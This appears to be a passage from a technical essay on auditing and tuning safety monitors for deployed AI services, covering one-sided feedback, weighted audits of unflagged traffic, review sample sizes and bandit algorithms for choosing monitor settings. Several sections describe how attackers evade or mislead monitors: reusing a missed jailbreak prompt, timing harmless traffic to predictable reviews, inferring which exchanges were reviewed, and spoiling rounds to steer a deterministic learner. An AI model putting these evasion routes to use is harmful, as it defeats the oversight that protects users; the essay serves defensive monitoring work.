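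The assumption doesn't hold with human reviewers. The algorithm for known traffic doesn't update after an abstention, so an attacker could send the same doubtful prompt a million times and trigger a million escalations. A deployer could save each verdict and reuse it for exact copies, but an attacker could easily vary the wording.

Computation is also a serious obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues say calculating the potential would typically take time exponential in d. A history of a million inputs contains about 10⁵³ sets of ten, and the potential for unknown traffic depends on which of these sets the class shatters. The methods for adaptive attackers are even less practical, because there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose a bank of 100 inputs from a million.

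A developer could still follow the reasoning behind the algorithm and escalate an input when plausible versions of the monitor disagree about it and benign traffic rarely contains anything like it. If benign inputs of that kind are common, it is often better to judge them and learn from the errors. Training several monitors and comparing their verdicts may be a poor way to estimate whether plausible versions disagree. The five guard models that Feng and colleagues trained nearly always agreed, even though they missed most of the unfamiliar failures.

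### Whether oversight can abstain and keep learning

AISI raises two related questions about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. It asks whether an oversight method could abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and how an overseer could learn as much as possible when agents abstain on some questions.

In the injection model, regret depends on the penalty for abstaining. If abstaining on attacks carries no penalty, the bounds above apply. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention carries a penalty c below ½. An attacker can send the midpoint of the gap each time and choose its label by a coin flip. The average penalty is then ½ for predicting and c for abstaining, so the learner's expected loss over T rounds is at least c·T, while the best cutoff in hindsight loses nothing. Regret therefore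 grows in proportion to the number of attacks. To keep it bounded, an overseer needs either a very small penalty for abstaining or a limit on how often anyone can attack.

Even a small limit on mistakes, such as forty-eight, may be too weak for the high-stakes settings AISI describes, where a single error could cause large-scale harm. A learner that is never wrong would be safer, but for classes with an infinite star number it may have to abstain on much ordinary traffic.

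The results on learning are more encouraging. The algorithm for known traffic uses labels only after mistakes, so it loses nothing if labels stay hidden whenever it abstains. When μ is unknown, the learner can't simply store the labels it sees, because its own decisions determine which ones it sees, so they aren't a fair sample. Blanchard and colleagues have it store every input without its label, use labels only after mistakes, and periodically start again with the full class of rules. Against an oblivious adversary, this achieves nearly the same tradeoff as before.

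But the pattern is usually reversed in a deployed monitor, which gets a label from a reviewer or a stronger model only when it escalates an exchange. Nobody checks the exchanges it judges harmless and lets through, so its misses normally go unnoticed, and an algorithm that learns only from its mistakes would learn nothing from them. An attacker who found one prompt that the monitor misjudged could use it indefinitely, and the limit of 48 mistakes would no longer hold unless the deployer also had a sample of unflagged exchanges labeled.

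## Auditing the traffic that was not flagged

A monitor's misses usually go unnoticed because human reviewers mostly see what it has flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess it in context. OpenAI also acts on reports from users, but someone who has obtained a harmful answer is unlikely to report it.

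Medicine has the same problem, because doctors usually order a definitive test only after a screening test looks abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Scans look abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have the disease. Among patients with biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying the biopsy rates to everyone in each group suggests about 67 cases among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan catches only about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

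Retraining a monitor only on reviewed exchanges can make the problem worse, because the training data will contain few of the attacks the monitor misses, and the new version will probably miss them too. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *PinSieve*, their account of a system at Pinterest that decides which posts need human review for low quality.

### Apple tasting

Theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback apple tasting. An inspector sorts apples by appearance and can find out whether one is rotten only by tasting it, but a tasted apple can't be sold. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study a version in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each input and sees the correct label only after predicting 1. For a monitor, predicting 1 means flagging an exchange for review.

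Suppose exactly one prompt in a huge collection is harmful, and the monitor must identify it. If the monitor received every label, it would make at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it gets no label when it lets the harmful prompt through, so an attacker can keep sending that prompt. Raman and colleagues show that the number of unavoidable mistakes then grows like √T over T rounds. If all prompts but one were harmful, the monitor could flag everything until it found the harmless one, making only one mistake.

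The remedy is to review some exchanges that look harmless. Suppose a learner that sees every label would miss at most M harmful inputs. If it instead reviews each exchange it would let through with probability q, each of those errors happens about 1/q times before a review reveals it. The expected cost, counting a miss and a needless review equally, is at most

M/q + qT.

The total of misses and extra reviews is smallest when the review rate q is √(M/T), which makes the total 2√(MT). Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved a bound of this form that also includes the learner's false positives. With M = 10 and T = 1,000,000 exchanges, the best review rate is about 0.3%, giving about 3,200 misses and as many extra reviews. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 reviews, the best rate rises to 10%, giving about 100 misses and 100,000 reviews.

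### What each decision costs and reveals

Apple tasting is a special case of partial monitoring, a theory of repeated decisions in which the learner may not see its own losses. A table of losses and a table of feedback define each problem, or "game". For a monitor, let a be the loss from a needless refusal, m the loss from a miss and c the loss from a review.

| Decision | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Feedback |
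|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 0 | m | None |
| Refuse without review | a | 0 | None |
| Send to a reviewer | c | c | The correct label |

A monitor that can only let exchanges through or send them to a reviewer faces the apple tasting problem. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to a service that either gives a cheap model's answer or pays for a stronger model's. Review has the lower expected loss when the probability of harm is above c/m, where c is the loss from a review and m is the loss from a miss. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a review, review is the better choice for any exchange with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

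Adding refusal without review turns the game into label-efficient prediction, in which the learner can decide by itself or pay for a label. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, showed that nearly all games with two possible outcomes fall into four classes, according to how the best achievable regret grows:

- trivial games, with no regret, where one decision is always best;
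- easy games, with regret of order √T;
- hard games, with regret of order T^(2/3);
- hopeless games, with regret of order T, where no decision reveals enough.

Under their criterion, the monitor's game is easy if a review costs less than am/(a + m), the expected cost of either letting an exchange through or refusing it at the probability of harm where the two cost the same. A review is then the best decision for doubtful exchanges, so the monitor gets labels where it most needs them. If a review costs more, it is never the best decision for its own sake, so the monitor must review some exchanges purely to learn, and the game is hard. Because a miss costs far more than a needless refusal, am/(a + m) is nearly equal to a, so the game is easy roughly when reviewing an exchange costs less than wrongly refusing one. An automated check would probably meet this condition, but two minutes of a person's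 time might not.

The rate for hard games comes from a tradeoff between the loss from reviewing and the loss from wrong decisions. After n reviews, the monitor's estimate of which decision is better has an error of order 1/√n, which can add about T/√n to the loss over T rounds. The reviews themselves add a loss of order n, and the sum n + T/√n is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3). *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound of the same T/√n form for learners with a fixed budget of n labels.

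### One method for random and hostile traffic

Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda (2022), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Partial Monitoring*, gave the first methods for these games that do well whether outcomes are random or adversarial, without needing to specify which in advance. On random outcomes, the methods' regret depends on Δ, the difference in average loss between the best decision and the next best. The table omits constants that depend on the game. Its figures are for a million rounds with Δ = 0.1, and the last row also assumes 1,000 units of corruption.

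| Outcomes | Easy games | Hard games |
|---|---|---|
| Random | R = log²T/Δ, or 1,900 | R = log²T/Δ², or 19,000 |
| Adversarial | √(T log T), or 3,700 | T^(2/3)·(log²T)^(1/3), or 58,000 |
| Random, with corruption C | R + √(CR), or 3,300 | R + (C²R)^(1/3), or 22,000 |

With this much corruption, regret stays far below the adversarial figure in hard games but comes close to it in easy games. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024) later reduced the growth of regret on random outcomes to a single logarithm in some games.

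These guarantees compare the learner with the best single decision, such as letting everything through, which is a poor standard for a monitor. A deployer could run a separate copy of the method for each range of scores. Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand (2024), in *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, did something similar to check simulated ten-class classifiers, running one learner per class to find which classes had an error rate above a tolerance. This took 73% fewer checks than a fixed plan at a tolerance of 20%, but only 15% fewer at 2.5%. Tolerances for a monitor are far lower, so the saving would probably be small.

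Balagopalan and colleagues' method bases each decision on the input's features and still achieves the √T and T^(2/3) rates, but it assumes that outcomes are random given the features and that the learner's set of models includes the correct one. A deployer therefore has to choose between a guarantee that covers hostile outcomes and one that makes full use of each input's features.

### A weighted audit

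A simpler procedure estimates the miss rate without any of these algorithms:

1. Before drawing the sample, fix a probability of review for every exchange, which may depend on its score but must never be zero.
2. Draw the exchanges at random, and record each one's probability along with its score and the version of the monitor.
3. Have reviewers label the sample.
4. Count each harmful exchange they find as 1/q exchanges, where q was its probability of review.

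A harmful exchange then counts as 1/q with probability q and as zero otherwise, which averages to one. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, gives an unbiased count of misses whatever errors the monitor makes. The miss rate is a ratio of two weighted counts, so it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose a specialised service handles a million exchanges in a month and reviews everything its monitor flags.

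| Group | Exchanges | Chance of review | Reviews | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Just below the threshold | 45,000 | 10% | 4,500 | 12 | 120 |
| Lower scores | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 | 1 | 200 |

Without weights, the monitor appears to have missed 13 of 913 harmful exchanges, or 1.4%. The weighted estimate is (120 + 200)/(900 + 120 + 200), or 26%.

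That estimate depends heavily on one exchange. It would be 12% if the reviewers had found no harmful exchanges among the lower scores, and 37% if they had found two. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical data. In their example, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected share of cases caught from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights, which makes estimates steadier but biases them. With a limit of 50, the monitor in the table would appear to miss only 16%.

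Reviewing more exchanges near the threshold is efficient because misses are probably more common there. For a fixed number of reviews, the weighted count varies least when the review rate q is proportional to the square root of the probability of harm. In the table, exchanges just below the threshold are about 13 times as likely to be harmful as those with lower scores, so they should be reviewed at less than four times the rate. The audit in the example reviewed them at twenty times the rate and should have moved some of those reviews to the lower scores. Lower scores always need some reviews because a monitor can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks, as Majhi and colleagues' word-based classifier was.

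An AI judge can make the estimate steadier. The judge labels every exchange, people label a random sample, and the deployer adjusts the judge's total by the weighted difference between the human labels and the judge's labels on that sample. Suppose the judge marks 150 of the 950,000 low-scoring exchanges as harmful, and people reviewing 0.5% of them find one harmful exchange that it missed and no other errors. Each reviewed exchange represents 200, so the estimate is 150 + 200 = 350. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an estimate of this kind stays unbiased even when the model that fills in the missing human labels is wrong, provided that people choose exchanges independently, with probabilities fixed in advance. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) applies similar weights to physicians' reviews of clinical AI systems to correct both an AI judge's false alarms and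 its misses.

The labels can also improve the monitor. Gao and colleagues retrained their model each month on a mixture of representative, recent and uncertain cases, and rejected any batch whose share of low-quality posts differed too much from the estimated natural share. If the lowest-scoring half of posts skipped review, this model would miss an average of 13.3% of low-quality posts, compared with 17.7% for a model retrained on a representative random sample. However, people may not have been trying to defeat that system. More labels also don't always help. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), 13 of 100 episodes of repairing safety classifiers failed the paper's acceptance test however large the audit was.

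### How many reviews it takes

If reviewers find no misses in n randomly chosen exchanges, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. With a miss rate of r, the probability of finding no misses is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The miss rate here is the share of all reviewed exchanges that are misses, not the share of attacks that the monitor misses.

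A deployer would therefore need to review about 3 million exchanges without finding a miss to show that fewer than one in a million is a miss. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or about 55 people working for a year. A single miss would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the sample would contain at least one miss 95% of the time, so the deployer could expect to succeed only if it were much lower.

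Even one in a million may be too weak a target. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, it allows 100 misses a day. In the earlier example, only 100 of the day's exchanges were harmful and the monitor missed five. To show that it missed no more than five, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 39 million exchanges without finding a miss. If there were six misses, a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing none of them.

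An automated reviewer could read 3 million exchanges. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people could check the resulting 3,000 flags in about 100 hours. But it would also overlook some of the monitor's misses. If it recognises only a share ρ of them, the upper bound becomes 3/(ρn), so a reviewer that recognises half would have to read 6 million exchanges for the same bound. Estimating ρ is difficult because it requires a fair sample of the monitor's misses, which the deployer lacks. For an attack that evades both the monitor and the reviewer, ρ could be close to zero.

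### Why a clean audit can't rule out a new attack

An audit measures how often misses occurred in a given period's traffic. That rate depends on how many people attacked as well as on how good the monitor was, so a monitor that never flagged anything would pass in a month without attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the similar point that a drug may have a side effect that nobody experienced in its trials.

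Someone may find a new jailbreak the day after an audit, and random sampling is slow to reveal one that is used rarely. If an attacker uses a prompt ten times on a day when reviewers read a random 3% of all traffic, the reviewers have only a 26% chance of seeing it. At a review rate of 0.01%, they would first see it after 10,000 uses on average. Audits are therefore better at finding jailbreaks that many people share than a single attack that could do great harm.

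### Random and secret selection

A deployer who reviewed every thousandth exchange would get a good sample of ordinary traffic, but an attacker who knew the rule could send harmless text whenever a review was due. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that learners without randomness also do worse in theory. When even the best rule in one of the classes they call hard makes k mistakes over T rounds, a randomized learner makes on the order of k + √T mistakes, while any deterministic learner makes on the order of √(kT) in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. With k = 1,000 and a million rounds, these expressions come to about 2,000 and 32,000.

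Random selection can also give a misleading sample if the attacker can see which inputs the reviewers chose. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe an attacker who sends numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. If the sampler keeps a number, the attacker moves to the upper half of the remaining range. If not, the attacker moves to the lower half. The next number sent is the midpoint of that half. The sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers sent, even though the sampler chose each one at random.

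This attack distorts the evidence about which kinds of exchange the monitor misses, so a developer who retrained on the sample could correct the wrong thing. It does not bias the weighted count of misses, because each new exchange still has its fixed chance of review. A larger sample can prevent the distortion. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that the sample is large enough if, apart from constants, the logarithm of the number of patterns of interest replaces the VC dimension in the usual sample-size formula. For 2³² patterns, about 517,000 sampled exchanges are enough to estimate every pattern's share of the traffic to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A one-point margin is far too coarse for misses that occur once in a million exchanges, so secrecy still matters.

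An attacker can infer which exchange a reviewer read if the review delays the answer or if the deployer suspends the account minutes after the exchange. Choosing the sample after the answer has gone out removes the delay. Waiting before suspending accounts would hide the reviews better, but it would also give attackers more time.

### Privacy limits

Almost all of the 3 million exchanges in such an audit would be harmless, and many would be private or commercially sensitive. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the AI company deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them, so nobody can sample those exchanges later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company's staff cannot review these customers' content.

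In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log any human access. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed the policy less than three months later, after businesses objected. The rule did not affect consumer plans, whose inputs and outputs Anthropic already retained.

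In August 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction separately, but some serious risks appear only across several. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the new system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the content.

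An automated reviewer could audit zero-retention traffic in the same way, by reading a random sample before the deployer deletes it and reporting only totals. But people could not check its verdicts on those exchanges. The deployer would have to measure the reviewer's error rates on other traffic, such as consumer chats, and assume they were similar on business traffic. Weighting can't replace that assumption, because exchanges that no person may read have no chance of being sampled for human review. If 20% of a service's traffic were closed to human reviewers, a human audit would apply only to the other 80%, and an attacker could avoid it by using a business account with zero retention.

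## Choosing between monitor settings without knowing whether traffic is hostile

An audit can show how well a monitor's current setting works, but often little about how another setting would have done. To find out, a deployer has to try the other setting on live traffic and accept its errors. Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who can learn what each slot machine pays only by playing it. In each of T rounds, the deployer uses one of K settings, such as thresholds, classifiers or review routes, and sees only that setting's loss.

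An operator with labelled exchanges can work out which ones each threshold on the same score would have flagged. Comparing two classifiers this way requires running both, and the operator can't tell from logs how attackers would have reacted to a setting that wasn't in use.

### Combining the errors into one loss

For each round, the operator can count the wrongful refusals F and the second checks E, estimate the misses M from an audit, and combine them as

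loss = (aF + cE + mM) / S.

The weights a, c and m set how much one refusal, one check and one miss count toward the loss. S scales the loss to between 0 and 1, as most bandit theorems require.

This scaling makes settings hard to tell apart when a miss is far worse than a wrongful refusal. Suppose each round is one exchange and a miss counts as much as 100,000 wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal then has a loss of 0.00001, and two settings with false positive rates of 0.05% and 0.38% differ by only 0.000000033 in average loss. Telling two settings apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, where Δ is the gap between their average losses, which is about 900 trillion rounds in this case.

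Larger rounds help. If each round covers 10,000 exchanges and 100 wrongful refusals count as a loss of 1, the same two settings have average losses of 0.05 and 0.38. But the loss can't go above 1, so even a catastrophic miss would count for no more than 100 wrongful refusals. The operator should therefore test settings for serious misses beforehand and allow only those that pass. A bandit method can then balance false positives, compute and minor misses.

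The examples that follow mostly use two monitor settings, a gap of 0.1 (ten wrongful refusals per round), and a million rounds. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would take 100 days to complete those rounds. Bandit researchers usually have advertising, recommendation or medical treatment in mind, so applying their theorems to monitors is an extrapolation.

### Optimism and caution

UCB1, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, gives each setting the benefit of the doubt until the operator has tried it often. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".) In round t, it uses the setting with the lowest value of

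average loss so far − √(2 log t / N),

where N is the number of times the operator has used that setting. On random losses, its regret is of order log(T)/Δ for two settings. In the example this is about 138, or 13,800 wrongful refusals in 100 days, ignoring constants.

An attacker can mislead UCB1 early on by spoiling only a few rounds. Suppose setting A has an average loss of 0.4 and B always loses 0.5. Whenever the operator uses A, the attacker floods the service with harmless prompts that A refuses, which raises A's loss to 1. Each bad result delays the next trial of A, so UCB1 uses it only about 110 times in a million rounds. Spoiling those rounds causes a regret of about 100,000. UCB1 makes no random choices, so anyone who knows its rule and the past losses can predict when it will try A. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) point out in *The best of both worlds* that UCB1's regret on adversarial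 losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

EXP3, the classical method for adversarial losses, chooses a setting at random, picking setting i with probability proportional to exp(−ηL̂ᵢ), where L̂ᵢ is the setting's estimated total loss and η is a learning rate. To estimate losses, it divides the chosen setting's observed loss by the probability of choosing that setting, much as a weighted audit does, and counts zero for the other settings. Its regret is of order √(KT log K) whatever the losses are. Audibert and Bubeck later removed the log K factor with a different rule, which reduces the order to √(KT), or about 1,414 in the example.

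EXP3 benefits little from benign traffic because its learning rate η must be small enough to keep a misleading run of losses from changing its choices much. A standard value for a million rounds is √(2 log K/(KT)), or about 0.0008 with two settings. If the settings' losses differed by a steady 0.1, EXP3 would still choose the worse setting 48% of the time after 1,000 rounds. Ignoring random variation, its regret over the million rounds would be about 830, compared with about 250 for UCB1. If the gap were 0.2, UCB1's regret would fall to about 130, while EXP3's would stay at about 830.

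### Two ways to combine them

Bubeck and Slivkins designed a single algorithm, SAO, to do nearly as well as UCB1 on random losses and nearly as well as EXP3 on adversarial ones. It starts by assuming that losses are random.

1. Toss a coin to choose the setting in each round, until the two estimated average losses are clearly different.
2. Then mostly use the better setting, but retry the other in round t with probability τ/(2t), where τ is the number of rounds that step 1 took.
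3. After each round, check that the gap is still about the same size and that each setting's plain average agrees with its weighted estimate.
4. If a check fails, switch permanently to EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3.

The retries must be rare enough to add little regret but frequent enough to reveal a change. Bubeck and Slivkins were surprised that both were possible. Up to constants, SAO's regret is at most (K/Δ)·log²T·log K on random losses and √(KT)·log^(3/2)T·log K on adversarial ones. In the example, these bounds are about 2,600 and 50,000, ignoring the constants.

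Bubeck and Slivkins describe SAO as a theoretical proof of concept. In the simplified version, step 1 ends when the estimates differ by 24C/√t, with C of order log T. If C were exactly log T, detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 11 million rounds, so the operator would choose between settings by coin toss for all one million rounds.

Auer and Chiang refined this design in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, reducing regret on random losses to order log(T)/Δ. To keep regret that low, the algorithm can make very few retries, so each test for an adversary is unreliable. It therefore switches only after a number of positive tests that grows like log T, or on strong evidence from other checks.

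A permanent switch is a poor fit for a monitor because an ordinary change in benign traffic might trigger it, or an attacker could trigger it deliberately, leaving the operator with only the adversarial guarantee from then on. These algorithms also need to know T in advance.

Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, started from EXP3 instead. Their algorithm, EXP3++, gives each setting a small extra chance of being tried, which shrinks if the setting looks clearly worse than the best one. It never switches modes, and it keeps its logarithmic guarantee even if an adversary contaminates some observations, provided the contamination doesn't reduce the gap between the best setting and the others by more than half on average.

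EXP3++ had a regret of order log³T/Δ on random losses. Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, reduced this to log²T/Δ, though they lost the guarantee for contaminated data. Their regret on adversarial losses is at most 4√(KT log K), or 4,700 in the example. The extra probability in their version is the smallest of

1/(2K), ½√(log K/(tK)) and 256·log t/(t·Δ̂²),

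where Δ̂ is a cautious estimate of the gap. Only the last of these depends on the gap, and for a gap of 0.1 it becomes the smallest after more than six trillion rounds. Over a million rounds, the algorithm would therefore not yet reduce its trials of the worse setting in response to the gap.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin achieved the best possible growth rates on both random and adversarial losses with one short rule in *Tsallis-INF* (2018). Bubeck recalls in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019) that he and Audibert had published the same rule in 2009, purely to remove the logarithm from EXP3's bound. Nobody had known that it also did so well on random losses.

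Each round has four steps.

1. Find the number x, smaller than every estimated total loss L̂ᵢ, that makes the probabilities wᵢ = 4/(η_t(L̂ᵢ − x))² add up to 1.
2. Draw a setting from these probabilities.
3. Observe its loss ℓ.
4. Add ℓ/wᵢ to that setting's L̂ᵢ and leave the others unchanged.

The learning rate η_t is 2/√t, so the operator needs to know neither T nor the gaps. The probabilities in step 1 minimise

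Σ wᵢL̂ᵢ − (4/η_t)·Σ √wᵢ.

The first sum favours settings with low estimated losses. The second, based on a quantity called Tsallis entropy, favours spreading the probability among them.

The probability of choosing a setting falls roughly with the inverse square of its estimated total loss, instead of exponentially as in EXP3. On random losses, a setting that is worse by Δ per round has an estimated total about Δt higher after t rounds, so its probability is about 1/(Δ²t). With a gap of 0.1, the worse setting is used about 1,400 times over a million rounds, and each use adds 0.1 to the regret, which gives the total of 138. Trying the setting much less often would leave too high a risk of misidentifying the best one.

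Attackers can also exploit these trials. After 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.1, Tsallis-INF still uses the worse setting about 0.8% of the time. If that setting let a jailbreak through, an attacker who sent it once per round would succeed after about 120 rounds on average, or 17 minutes on the service in the example. This is another reason to include only settings that are safe enough to use alone.

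Zimmert and Seldin show that, with the standard loss estimates in step 4, regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 on any losses. On random losses, the main term of their bound is (4 log T + 12)/Δ for each worse setting. They also analyse an estimate with less variance, which subtracts ½ from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then adds ½ back to every setting's estimate. It omits this correction for settings with very low probabilities. With this estimate and a learning rate of 4/√t, the main terms become 2√(KT) and (log T + 3)/Δ. The table gives the complete bounds for the example.

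| Loss estimate | Random losses | Any losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 750 | 5,700 |
| Reduced variance | 990 | 3,100 |

The reduced-variance bound on random losses is higher here because it includes a term of 28K log T, which comes to about 770.

### Why the same rule works for both

The proof relies on what Zimmert and Seldin call a self-bounding property. Let w_{t,i} be the expected probability of using setting i in round t, and let i* be the best setting. Leaving out smaller terms, the argument goes as follows.

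1. For any losses, the analysis gives regret ≤ B·Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} √(w_{t,i}/t), for some constant B.
2. The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. Regret is therefore at most 2B√(KT), which is the adversarial bound.
3. If the losses are random, regret also equals Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} Δᵢw_{t,i}, because each use of setting i costs Δᵢ on average.
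4. For any positive numbers, B√(w/t) ≤ ½(Δw + B²/(Δt)).
5. Applying this to every term in step 1 gives regret ≤ ½·regret + ½·B²·Σ_{i≠i*} (log T + 1)/Δᵢ.
6. Subtracting half the regret from both sides and doubling gives regret ≤ B²·Σ_{i≠i*} (log T + 1)/Δᵢ, which is the logarithmic bound.

On random losses with fixed gaps, regret can't stay near the adversarial bound, because the algorithm would have to keep using worse settings often, and the inequality in step 1 rules that out. The argument still works if the equation in step 3 holds only up to a fixed error, which is how Zimmert and Seldin cover corrupted feedback. It also works if an adversary raises or lowers all the losses together but leaves the gaps unchanged.

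Zimmert and Seldin tested this last case over 10 million rounds. The best setting's average loss alternated between 0 and 1 − Δ, the other settings' average loss was always Δ higher, and each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB1's regret grew almost in proportion to T. So did the regret of Thompson sampling, which picks each setting with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best. Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

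An attack wave could have a similar effect on a monitor. Suppose setting A has a loss of 0.9 per round during the wave and setting B has a loss of 1.0. After 10,000 such rounds, UCB1 has used B about 900 times. When the wave ends, A's loss would drop to 0 and B's to 0.1. If UCB1 happens to use B first, B's average falls and UCB1 chooses it again. A's recorded average stays near 0.9 because UCB1 has stopped using it, so the operator is left with the worse setting until losses rise again.

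On purely random losses, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret and Tsallis-INF with reduced variance came close behind. UCB1, EXP3 and EXP3++ did worse. The original proof for random losses requires a single best setting. However, adding copies of the best setting did not increase regret in the experiments, and Ito removed the requirement in 2021.

### When the best setting has a small loss

A good monitor should have a low loss in most rounds, and a newer algorithm has a smaller regret bound when it does. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, 2026) modifies Tsallis-INF so that its regret on any losses is of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best setting. The algorithm does not need to know L*. Its learning rate falls as the observed losses add up, rather than with every round.

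Suppose the better of two settings has an average loss of 0.01 and the other 0.02. Over a million rounds, L* is 10,000, so √(KL*) is about 141, compared with about 1,414 for the ordinary adversarial guarantee, √(KT). Because the gap Δ is only 0.01, the logarithmic guarantee, log(T)/Δ, is about 1,380, which is hardly better than √(KT). A bound based on L* would be more useful than either for a monitor like this. Zhang's algorithm also keeps the logarithmic guarantee for random losses with a single best setting, which becomes useful when gaps are larger.

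### Settings that depend on the request

A strict threshold might suit chemistry questions but block too many requests for recipes. In a contextual bandit, the operator sees features of each request before choosing a setting. Regret compares the results of the operator's choices with those of the best rule for choosing settings based on these features.

A simple approach is to run a separate copy of Tsallis-INF for each topic. With 100 topics and 10,000 rounds for each, the adversarial rate adds up to 100·√(2 × 10,000), or about 14,000, which is ten times the figure for a single copy run over all 1,000,000 rounds. Learning is slower because no copy can use data from the others.

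Linear contextual bandits share information by assuming that each setting's loss is a weighted sum of d features. Earlier best-of-both-worlds methods kept a weight for every rule they considered, which would mean about 10⁸⁸ rules for ten features, two settings and a million rounds. Kuroki, Rumi and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits*, gave the first methods that avoid this. Kato and Ito (2024), in *LC-Tsallis-INF*, then reduced the growth of regret on random losses from log²T to log T with an algorithm that is easier to implement than an earlier one with the same rate. Up to constants, their bounds are

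- random losses: L√K·(d + 1/λ)·log(T)/Δ;
- adversarial losses: √(√K·(d + 1/λ)·T).

Here each kind of request has a probability of at least 1/L, and λ is small if some combination of features rarely varies. With ten features, λ = 0.1 and 100 equally common kinds of request, the logarithmic bound in the running example is about 390,000 and the adversarial bound is about 5,300. The adversarial bound also covers random losses, so the logarithmic bound gives no stronger guarantee for a million rounds.

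Two 2025 papers extend these results. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Li, Aleksić and colleagues, 2025) covers learners that choose several options at once and see the loss of each, as an operator might when running several classifiers on one request. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √T on adversarial losses and log T on random ones, including random losses with limited corruption. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) covers learners that pay for feedback, as a deployer pays reviewers.

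Other recent results assume random data throughout. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, compete with the best rule in a given class without assuming that any model of the losses is correct. Their method's regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as a power of log T if near-ties between rules are rare enough. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) does assume a correct model, and proves a regret bound of order √(KT log M) that holds with high probability for K settings and M candidate models. With two settings, a million rounds and 2³² models, that expression is about 6,700.

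The guarantees from Kuroki and colleagues, Kato and Ito, and Li and colleagues allow adversarial losses, but they assume that the requests' features are random draws from one distribution, so they don't cover an attacker who writes the requests. Separate copies of Tsallis-INF don't need this assumption, because the adversarial bound for each copy holds for any sequence of losses. An operator who expects attackers to craft unusual requests may therefore be better off with a few broad topics than with a detailed linear model.

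### What expected regret hides

Most of these bounds, including those for Tsallis-INF, apply to pseudo-regret, which compares the learner's average loss with that of the setting that is best on average. Regret can be negative in some runs, because a learner that changes settings at the right time can beat every fixed setting. A method with a regret of −1,000 in 99 runs out of 100 and 99,000 in the other has an average regret of zero, but a deployer gets only one run and has a 1% chance of a regret of 99,000.

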